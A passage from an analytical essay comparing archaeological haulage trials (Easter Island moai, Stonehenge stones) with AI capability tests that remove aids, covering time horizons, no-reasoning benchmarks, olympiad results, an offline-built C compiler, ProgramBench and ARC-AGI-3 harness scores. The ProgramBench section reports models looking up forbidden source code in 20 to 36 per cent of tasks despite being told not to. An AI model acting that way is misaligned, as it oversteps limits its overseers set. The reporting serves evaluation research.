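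Jo Anne Van Tilburg, who directs a long-running survey of the statues, told Callaway that this was "a stunt and not an experiment", because the replica was the wrong shape. In *Walking moai and “Levitated Mass”*, she accepts that the method worked "at least to a certain extent" but doubts that any upright method suits the island's terrain. Other critics made the same point about the path in Hawaii, according to Archaeology Magazine's *How To Move a Moai* (2013). Van Tilburg's own team had moved a full-size replica horizontally on the island itself in 1998.

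Lipo and Hunt (2025) reply to these critics in *The Walking Moai Hypothesis*, mostly with evidence from the island. They studied 962 statues, including 62 along the roads. Just over half of the road statues lie within two kilometres of the quarry, and the numbers fall with distance, as one would expect if statues broke or toppled on the way. The roads are about 4.5 metres wide and have a concave cross-section. Lipo had also told Callaway that statues tend to lie on their backs where the road slopes up from the quarry and on their faces where it slopes down, which is how upright statues would fall.

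Unlike the trial, this evidence bears on what the islanders did, but it is only suggestive. Sue Hamilton, a professor of prehistory at University College London, offered other explanations for the road statues' different shape in Live Science's *Easter Island statues may have 'walked' thanks to 'pendulum dynamics'*. For instance, the statues might have had a different ceremonial purpose, or less expert carvers might have made them. She thinks the work confirms that upright movement was possible but "does not prove that it happened".

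Lipo told Live Science that the 2012 trial was not designed to test ideas about crew size. The team wanted to use as few people as it could, which is closer to a search for the minimum than anything in the Stonehenge trials, but the trial showed only that 18 people were enough. For the 2025 paper, he and Hunt calculated the forces on the road statues and concluded that 15 to 60 people could start one moving, depending on its size, and 5 to 25 could keep it going. If they are right, the statues don't support some writers' argument that the island once had a huge population, though they aren't evidence of a small one either, since a large population can also use small crews.

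### Load per person

The load per hauler gives a rough comparison of the trials. The loads exclude the sledges, and some sources use tons rather than tonnes, which makes little difference here.

| Trial | Method and ground | Load (tonnes) | Crew | Load per person (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson, 1954 | Sledge on level grass | 1.5 | 32 | 47 |
| Atkinson, 1954 | Sledge on rollers | 1.5 | 12, plus people moving rollers | Under 125 |
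| Heyerdahl, 1950s | Statue lying on logs | 12 | 180 | 67 |
| Heyerdahl and Pavel, 1986 | Statue upright | 8 or 15 | 20 or 16 | 400 or 940 |
| Richards and Whitby, 1994 | Greased rails, uphill | 40 | 130 | 308 |
| Richards and Whitby, 1994 | Greased rails, downhill | 40 | 60 | 667 |
| Menter Preseli, 2000 | Greased sledge in west Wales | 3 | 40 | 75 |
| Young, 2010 | Balls in grooved rails | 4 | 7 | 571 |
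| Lipo and Hunt, 2012 | Replica upright on a smooth path | 4.35 | 18 | 242 |
| Harris, 2016 | Sledge on fixed logs, flat | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| English Heritage, 2018 | Rollers on muddy ground | 4 | 40 to 50 | 80 to 100 |

The figures range from 47 to 940 kilograms, and differences in method explain only part of that range. Several crews were sized for reasons unrelated to the stone. English Heritage wanted as many visitors as possible to try, and Richards and Whitby used everyone who came. Each figure is therefore a load people are known to have managed by that method, and some crews could probably have managed much more.

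The count also leaves out the people needed to carry logs for the twelve men with Atkinson's rollers, and to cut, lay and grease the rails in 1994. A larger crew without rails might use less labour overall for a single journey of a few hundred metres, but for moving 80 sarsens 30 kilometres, the rails would probably save many times the labour they required.

The ranking changes if we multiply the load per person by the distance covered in an hour. Harris's students achieved 216 tonne-metres per person per hour, although only in a short pull. Lipo and Hunt's crew achieved 36. The crew that moved the upright statue in 1986 achieved only a little over 2, on the newspaper's numbers, even though it had one of the highest loads per person. A crew that rocks a statue can be small because it does not have to drag the statue's weight along the ground, but the statue advances only a short step at a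 time.

### Technique and materials

Heyerdahl's team in the 1950s moved a statue with ropes, logs and 180 people. In 1986, another team did it with ropes and about a ninth as many people. The earlier team could have done the same, but nobody had yet thought of the better way to use the ropes. The 1950s trial correctly showed that 180 people were enough, but anyone who took 180 as the number the islanders needed would have been badly wrong.

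The same thing happened within single trials. By 1994 Richards and Whitby had tipped their 40-tonne upright into its hole, but it rested at a slant and the volunteers could not pull it vertical with ropes alone. They then ran the ropes to an A-shaped timber frame, which acted as a lever and raised their pull to about 12 tonnes, twice the most they had managed without it. This let them crank the stone upright a little at a time. Builders at Stonehenge certainly had timber and rope. A tester who had stopped after the direct pull might have concluded that the job needed twice as many people, when the same crew could do it with a timber frame. Lipo and Hunt's crew likewise failed for days with the same replica and ropes that later worked.

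A technique that needs fewer workers can take longer. Ninety people hauled the ten-tonne lintel up a ramp in about three hours, then spent more than four hours nudging it the last ten centimetres into position. Richards and Whitby also tested a timber platform that workers build up in layers under the stone as they lever it upwards. They did not raise the stone to its full height this way, but they estimate that 20 people could raise a lintel one metre a day. A society with few people and plenty of time would prefer the platform, while one that could gather a festival crowd might prefer the ramp.

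The permitted materials alone therefore don't determine how many people a job takes. Each new technique can only lower the smallest number known to be enough. AI testers do much the same when they find a better prompt for a model with unchanged weights and tools.

But the islanders could have used a method that an engineer worked out in the 1980s only if they had worked it out too. Lipo and Hunt point to island traditions in which the statues walked from the quarry, which is some reason to think that they had. Young's ball method has weaker support. He got the idea from carved stone balls that archaeologists have found near stone circles in Aberdeenshire and Orkney, but none have turned up around Stonehenge, so he has to suppose that builders there used wooden ones that rotted. There is no direct evidence for or against greased rails. Richards and Whitby lifted their rails after five passes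 of the loaded sledge and found no trace on the chalk, so excavators would probably not find traces of the builders' rails even if they had used them.

Susan Greaney, senior historian at English Heritage, argues that the builders of Stonehenge may not have wanted to save labour at all. Photographs from 1915 on the Indonesian island of Nias show people in ceremonial dress hauling a huge stone, an occasion that included feasts and dances. If Stonehenge was like that, the crews may have been several times larger than any trial could show to be necessary, and the builders would have welcomed the extra people.

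### The Altar Stone

The trials also cannot show whether people moved a particular stone at all. The Altar Stone is a six-tonne block of sandstone near the centre of Stonehenge. In *A Scottish provenance for the Altar Stone of Stonehenge* (2024), Clarke, Kirkland and colleagues reported the ages and chemistry of mineral grains in fragments of the stone. Sandstone forms from the debris of older rocks, so the mixture of grain ages is a clue to where it formed. The mixture closely matched that of the Old Red Sandstone of the Orcadian Basin in north-east Scotland, at least 750 kilometres from Stonehenge. Clarke and colleagues argue that the many natural barriers along the way would have made it very difficult to haul the stone overland, which suggests that it came by sea and that Neolithic Britain was highly organised.

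The stone trials give this argument only weak support. Hauling six tonnes overland would be slow, but it does not look impossible. If each person pulled as much as the Welsh volunteers did in 2000, it would take 80 people, and at the volunteers' pace of a mile a day the journey would last about fifteen months. The sea route has less experimental support. Atkinson's canoes floated a much smaller stone on a river, and in the one attempt described here to take a bluestone out to sea, the stone sank. A single failure by inexperienced volunteers is weak evidence about what skilled Neolithic sailors could do, but nobody has yet shown that such sailors could have carried six tonnes down the coast of Britain.

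A third possibility is that ice carried the Altar Stone part of the way south. During the ice ages, glaciers picked up rocks and dropped them far from where they had formed. *From Highlands to Henge* (Clarke, Veness and colleagues, 2026) examines whether ice could have moved the stone, alongside the land and sea routes, and its abstract describes how the stone travelled as uncertain. Curtin University, where Clarke works, says future research will look into "possible transport routes used by prehistoric communities", so the team evidently still expects that people moved it at least some of the distance. If ice shortened the journey, the stone is weaker evidence of long-distance organisation than the 2024 paper supposed.

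According to a June 2026 blog post, *First Look at Clarke et al. (2026)*, the 2026 paper's best match for the stone's source was Sarclet in Caithness, with a p-value of 0.96 on a test that compares two sets of grain ages. Two samples from the same source would differ at least as much as these do 96 per cent of the time, which is not the same as a 96 per cent chance that the stone came from Sarclet. Samples from Braemore, Kirtomy and Portskerra also passed the test, and the post compares the result to finding "one possible needle in a very large and varied haystack". The exact source matters because a glacier can carry a stone only along the path of its ice.

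The bluestones have prompted a similar dispute. Hellier reported that the ice theory had come to seem unlikely because nobody had found other bluestones around Stonehenge, where a glacier should have left some. If the Millennium Stone had arrived on schedule in September 2000, without lorries or winches, it would have removed a doubt about whether people could have brought the bluestones from Wales, but geologists would still have had to look for stray bluestones.

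## Testing AI models with aids removed

The organisers of the Millennium Stone's journey planned to avoid lorries and winches, but they used both when they ran into trouble. AI testers can keep to their rules more easily because they control what reaches the model and what it may send back. They have removed written reasoning, outside tools and internet access, and measured what models could still do.

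### The time horizon

Testers need a common scale to compare results from very different tasks. METR uses the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

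METR gets the human times by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, say that there are usually about four human attempts per task. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead.

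The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are numbers that METR fits for each model. In this equation, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), fall by the same factor every time the task length doubles. At the horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and log₂ t = α/β. If a model has a one-hour horizon and its odds halve with each doubling, its odds are one to two on two-hour tasks, a 33 per cent chance, and four to one on 15-minute tasks, an 80 per cent chance.

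A horizon is an average, and a model's success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt at a particular two-hour task would therefore probably not help much.

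The human times are probably the weakest part of the measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

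### Answering without written reasoning

Most recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps because a model produces text one token at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token. A model that has to total a column of figures immediately must do the whole sum within that amount, but if it can write first, it can keep a running total, as a person does with pencil and paper.

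*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, reports what models can do without writing out any reasoning before they answer. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. They used special prompts and limits on the output format to prevent the models from writing out reasoning first.

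The human times in this study are how long a task takes a person with a calculator, paper and pencil but no AI. Some benchmarks came with such times, and the researchers ran small trials to get others. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest, after showing it examples of real times. They then fitted the same kind of curve as METR. GPT-5.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about three minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

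Ward and colleagues also used a second scale that does not depend on human times. They let o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, reason in writing and attempt each question eight times, and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens, or roughly a thousand words. This token count doubled every 437 days. On the first scale, the growth rate stayed roughly the same when they kept only the questions with measured human times. As with METR's trend, the evidence is stronger for the yearly doubling than for the three-minute estimate.

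The rule restricts models less on some questions than on others. When a question calls for a long program, a model can use the early lines as working for the later ones, although adding such questions did not change the doubling time much. Some questions also ask for facts, which a model can recall with hardly any reasoning, so Ward and colleagues accept that their figure measures reasoning imperfectly.

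They describe the result as a lower bound because better elicitation could raise it, which is right for the questions they used. They add that different questions might also give a higher figure, but that figure would be a bound on a different ability, not a tighter bound on this one.

### Three minutes and 27 hours

Models reach far longer time horizons with written reasoning and tools. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements, in which public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is 540 times as long as three minutes, but not all of the difference can be credited to written reasoning.

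METR's models also had tools, so they could run a command, look at the result and try something else over many steps. The tasks differed too. METR uses mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A 540-fold gap is less than three orders of magnitude, so the choice of tasks alone could produce a gap that large, even for a single model with the same aids. The models also differed, and METR's earlier series has no horizon for GPT-5.5 that could link the two sets of results.

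The time people need for a task is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's earlier data on 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take two, but difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same pattern holds for Ward and colleagues' questions, a small improvement could raise GPT-5.5's horizon without reasoning from three minutes to nearly half an hour.

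Ward and colleagues' own study contains better evidence for the value of written reasoning. They say that models without written reasoning rarely solved a question that o3-mini could not solve with it. So o3-mini, an older model, used written reasoning to solve nearly every question that GPT-5.5 could solve when it had to answer at once. The comparison isn't quite fair, because o3-mini had eight attempts at each question. A proper test would run GPT-5.5 on the same questions with and without written reasoning, with the same number of attempts.

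### Examination rules

Student competitions limit time and tools, and their problems are new, so a model can't have memorised the answers. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both entered models under the rules of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in which school students write proofs, and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams write programs.

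| Contest | Time limit | System | Problems solved | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO, July 2025 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | OpenAI experimental model | 5 of 6 | None |
| IMO, July 2025 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Gemini Deep Think | 5 of 6 | None |
| ICPC, September 2025 | 5 hours | OpenAI models | 12 of 12 | Running code, no internet |
| ICPC, September 2025 | 5 hours | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 | Running code |

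Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points at the IMO, just enough for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on the company's test conditions in his blog post *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and that only 26 of the 630 students scored higher.

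A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points with much more help. Experts translated the problems into a formal language such as Lean and translated the proofs back, and the computing took two to three days. The 2025 system read the problems as the students did and finished within the time limit. The upper bound on the help and time AI needs to solve olympiad problems therefore fell sharply in a year. Because the systems were different, this does not show that the older ones could have done as well with less help or time.

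But the organisers wrote these rules to keep the contest fair between students, and the rules don't remove all of a computer's advantages. The limit of four and a half hours doesn't restrict how much work a computer can do in that time. Gemini explored many possible solutions at the same time and combined them, which no student can do. Luong and Lockhart don't say how much computing it used, so the result sets no upper bound on that amount.

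Google DeepMind also trained this version on theorem-proving data, gave it access to a collection of good solutions to other problems, and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. This is not obviously unfair, since students also prepare with old solutions and coaches. However, Luong and Lockhart do not make clear whether Gemini could consult the collection during the examination, which students could not do. The IMO confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them, so we have only the company's word for what aids it used.

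At the ICPC, the systems could write programs and run them. A university team has three students and one computer. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes several Gemini agents that each proposed solutions, tested them and then improved them using all the agents' attempts. Gemini would have come second among the 139 teams, and it solved one problem that no university team solved. Lin and Cheng also report that a similar version reaches gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 finals, but this is weaker evidence because those problems had been public for a year or more.

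OpenAI solved all twelve problems in the contest, one more than the best university team. According to OpenAI staff quoted by Willison (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Its first submission was correct for eleven problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions.

The contest rules allow repeated submissions, so the ninth was legitimate, but needing nine tries changes what the success shows. For the hardest problem, the lower bound applies to a model with nine tries and a judge who rejects wrong answers, and few people have such a judge at work. The other eleven problems, like the five at the IMO, show that the systems could also pick a right answer without such a judge.

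### A C compiler built offline

A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written one for the programming language C. He put the cost at just under $20,000, over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler, 100,000 lines long, could compile a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. It could also compile several large programs, such as the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, and the game Doom. It passed 99 per cent of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

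Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, later reviewed the code. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes him as saying that it resembled a "competent textbook implementation". Carlini himself lists several faults. The compiler's programs run less efficiently than those of GCC, the established free C compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off, and attempts to add features often broke existing ones.

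The agents never had internet access, but they had GCC and relied on it in several ways. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up on ordinary PC processors. Claude's version was more than 60 kilobytes, over Linux's limit of 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that piece. Claude's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still faulty, so Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration video.

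GCC helped most with debugging. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then wrote a harness that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in those files, and if it failed, the harness could narrow the search by compiling some of them with GCC instead. This let each agent work on a different fault.

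Nobody can tell whether the Kon-Tiki's crew needed the tug that towed them out of Callao. There is some evidence that the agents needed GCC, because they were stuck until they had it to compare against, though Carlini might have found another way to divide the work. He also says that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The result is therefore a lower bound on what Claude can do with GCC, good test suites and an expert who improves the harness when the work stalls, and it does not show that Claude could have written a C compiler if none had existed.

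Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation, which usually means the programmers have never seen the code they are replacing. Cutting off the internet doesn't achieve that, because Opus 4.6's training data very probably included the source code of existing C compilers, and nobody can switch off what the model learned from it.

### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) applies a similar restriction to many programs at once. The testers gave nine models 200 finished programs with their instruction manuals and asked them to write new code that behaved the same way. They set file permissions so that the models could run each program but not read it, and they ran every attempt in a container, a sealed-off software environment, with no network connection. Hidden tests, typically several hundred per program, compared the copy with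 the original.

No model passed all the tests for any program. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests for 3 per cent of the programs.

One of the 200 programs is tinycc, a small C compiler. Opus 4.6 failed to reproduce it fully, although the same model had written a larger C compiler for Carlini, who did not require every test to pass. Opus 4.6's runs on ProgramBench cost about $11 per program, against nearly $20,000 for Carlini's compiler, and used a single agent that could not see the tests. In 98 per cent of all ProgramBench runs, the model submitted its work before reaching the limits on time and steps, whereas Carlini's harness never let the agents stop. Yang and colleagues' zeros are therefore a poor guide to what these models could do offline with more money and a harness that kept them working.

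The researchers also tested whether they needed to block internet access. They gave four models access and told them not to look up the source code. Nine AI judges examined the record of each attempt. By majority vote, they found violations in 20 to 36 per cent of the tasks for the three stronger models, and in 1 per cent for the weakest. Most violations were lookups of the original code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57 per cent of the stronger models' tasks, so the true rate is uncertain. Yang and colleagues reasonably concluded that it was safer to block the internet than to forbid its use.

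It is harder to stop a model from using what it remembers. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), which also uses ProgramBench, prints a prompt that tells the model to work from observed behaviour even if it recognises the program, under threat of disqualification and an online "wall of shame". A judge can catch a download but, as with remembered repairs, can hardly detect whether the model recalled the program.

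Yang and colleagues also tried requiring a different programming language from the original's, so that a model that remembered the original code couldn't simply copy it out. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did markedly worse under this rule, perhaps because they had been relying on memory or because the new language suited them less. But all three GPT models improved by about 4 per cent. The models had always been free to choose another language, so the rule only removed options and could not raise the best achievable result. If the improvement was not just noise, the GPT models had been choosing badly, and their ordinary scores understated what they could do.

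### Why remove an aid

One reason to remove an aid is to find out how much it contributes. This works best when the tester changes nothing else, but even then one aid can substitute for another. For example, a model might be able to add up a page of figures either by writing out the sum or by running a short program. If a tester removes one aid at a time, the model will use the other and do just as well. The tester may conclude that neither aid matters, although the model would usually fail with both removed. Testing all four combinations of the two aids avoids this mistake.

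Removing aids can also show what a poorly equipped user could get from a model, but only if the test imposes the same restrictions the user faces. Carlini's agents had no internet access, but Claude was running on a paid online service. The project therefore provides little evidence of what someone offline could do, since that person would need a model with downloadable weights and a computer that could run it.

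A third use of testing without aids is to leave a margin. If a model breaks into a practice server without internet access, an attacker with both the model and the web can do at least as much, so nobody has to work out exactly which websites the attacker might consult. Such tests also help a company that wants its system to keep working when the search tool is down. However, a low score without aids is no reason to think that a model is harmless with them.

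### Models trained to use the aid

The main objection to these tests is that developers train models to use the aids that testers remove. A model that has learned to reason in writing before every difficult answer may do badly when it has to answer at once, only because it is not used to doing so. Ward and colleagues accept that this could have lowered their estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress on WeirdML V2, a benchmark without external tools, had not sped up as it had on other measures. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working without tools, but warns that it has too little early data on the benchmark to be confident.

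The Bavarian volunteers had a similar handicap when they first used stone adzes, before they had practised and improved the handles, but they still succeeded with their first oak. Likewise, a handicap can only lower a model's score, so whatever the model achieves without the aid is a valid lower bound on its capability.

The handicap is also not an error if the test is meant to show what a user without the aid would get. That user has the same model with the same habits, unless he has the weights and can afford to retrain it.

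The objection is right, however, when the tester wants to measure what the aid contributes. If a model's score falls from 80 per cent to 30 without written reasoning, the fall may come partly from losing the aid and partly from never having practised without it. To separate the two, the tester could train the model to answer immediately and then test it again. If the score rises to 50, lack of practice accounted for at least 20 of the 50 points lost. Because retraining changes the weights, the new score is a lower bound on what someone with access to the weights could make of the original model, not on what that model can do as it stands.

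Ward and colleagues found a doubling time of 373 days without written reasoning, about twice the 182 days METR's researchers had found on software tasks with it. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues think this is because most of the later progress came from written reasoning. That probably explains much of the gap. But developers also began to train models heavily on written reasoning after GPT-4, so the handicap of answering without it may have grown with each new model. If so, the ability to reason without writing has grown faster than measured. Retraining a few models from before and after this change to answer at once would show how much faster.

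## When the harness changes: the ARC-AGI-3 scores

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a milder form of this handicap in 2026. It could reason in writing before each answer, but the harness deleted that reasoning before the next answer. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop. The leading models scored less than 1 per cent on it in March 2026, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. Better models explain part of that rise, and a change of harness explains much of the rest.

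### The games and the scoring

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine rules the player has already worked out. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

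The score depends on how many actions the model takes to finish each level. If a typical successful person takes h actions and the model takes a actions, it gets (h/a)² for that level, with a small, capped bonus for beating the human count. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. Reasoning and tool use do not count as actions. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on.

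Suppose a model finishes three levels of a five-level game. It matches the human count on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and four times as many on the third. Its score for the game is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/16) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 11 per cent

So a model can finish more than half the levels and still score 11 per cent. But the models of March 2026, which scored below 1 per cent, had finished hardly any levels. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human count, so any level it finishes earns about 4 per cent or more.

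ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. This public set is easier than the rest, and anyone can study it before building a system to play it. ARC Prize does not put public-set scores on its official leaderboard. It uses another 55 games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models through their makers' online services. The last 55 are for an annual competition, and hardly anyone outside ARC Prize has seen them.

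### The case for a plain harness

ARC Prize gave every model the same few lines of instruction and no tools. It told the models only that they were playing a game, that they should try to win, and that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

The harness is this austere because ARC Prize wants to know how well a model copes with a problem nobody prepared it for. Its human testers, at a test centre in San Francisco, solved the games without instructions or tools. If a model can do the same only after a programmer has studied the games and written strategies for it, part of the score measures the programmer's work. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public set by replaying human players' moves. A uniform harness also allows a fair comparison between models from different companies. ARC Prize expects to miss little by leaving other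 harnesses out, because if an idea for a harness is general enough, developers will build it into their models, as they did with written reasoning, which began as a prompting technique.

ARC Prize also had some evidence that hand-made harnesses transfer badly. Researchers at Duke University built one with access to only three of the public games, and ARC Prize then ran Claude Opus 4.6 with and without it on the full public set. On a variant of the game TR87, the model scored 0 without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 both with and without it.

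The Duke researchers' harness worked on one new game, TR87, and failed on another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* mistakenly describes this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one, but TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had. A tester who had tried only TR87 would have badly overestimated the harness, so ARC Prize was right to be cautious. However, the result doesn't establish the technical report's conclusion that success on games the designers have seen fails to carry over to games they haven't.

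### What GPT-5.6 Sol lost between moves

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) begins with a puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, yet it scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private set. OpenAI staff read through some of its games and traced much of the trouble to the way the harness handled each turn:

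1. The model received the current grid and a record of earlier moves. It reasoned privately, often for a long time, about what the objects were and what each control might do.
2. It replied with an action and a brief note.
3. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply, but deleted the private reasoning.
4. On the next turn the model could see which action it had taken but not the thinking behind it, so it had to work out the game afresh.
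5. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and the model lost its early moves and notes.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters hold about 42 grids at most. In one public game, the sixth level takes a person about 50 actions, and a model may take up to 250 before ARC Prize stops it. Long before reaching that limit, the model would no longer have access to its first attempts at that level or to anything it had learned on the previous five.

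OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning in the record from turn to turn. Compaction replaces old material with a summary when the record gets too long. With both, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on this set.)

Neither setting contains any information about the games. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, and any developer can switch them on. It also trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. A harness that deletes this reasoning therefore favours models that put more of their thinking into the visible reply. This is a strong argument, and Chollet largely accepted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his view that harnesses "custom-made to solve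 the benchmark" are off limits, while general settings open to every customer are fair. He conceded that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize still runs the plain harness, now called the Standard harness, alongside a second one, the Provider Adapter. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the Provider Adapter as preserving the model's reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the Standard harness by arguing that it supplies all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down. A model that fails to write down what it will need later has a real weakness, and the Standard score reflects it. But that score is only a lower bound on what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, and OpenAI showed that the bound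 was very loose.

### The same model in different harnesses

Other groups got much higher scores on the public set with their own harnesses. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything it has seen so far, and plans with the program. NVIDIA used AVO, which adds a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the model when it gets stuck. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model in the table.

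| Model | Harness | Test set | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading models, March 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2 |
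| Claude Opus 5 | Nvidia's AVO | Public | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores on the public set are the most useful comparison, because the model and the games stay the same. When Schema scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. This gave Schema an advantage, but it can hardly explain a gap of 57 points.

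The 13.3 per cent was a valid lower bound when ARC Prize measured it and it still is. As an upper bound on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do on those games, it was about 82 points too low. The March 2026 scores weren't valid upper bounds either, since ARC Prize had already seen Opus 4.6 go from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game with the Duke harness. Somebody had to find a better technique to get the higher scores, just as somebody had to work out how to walk the Easter Island statues before twenty people could move what 180 had once hauled.

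The models have also improved a great deal. OpenAI's best score on the semi-private set with the Standard harness rose from 7.8 per cent in July to 62.7 per cent in September. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is the fair comparison, and that much of the press, including TNW, had instead compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8 per cent without it.

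That mistake is easy to make. The Decoder's headline about GPT-5.6 Sol beating Opus 5 is based on scores of 38.3 per cent against 30.2, which come from different harnesses and different games. Even ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 in the same column, without naming the harness.

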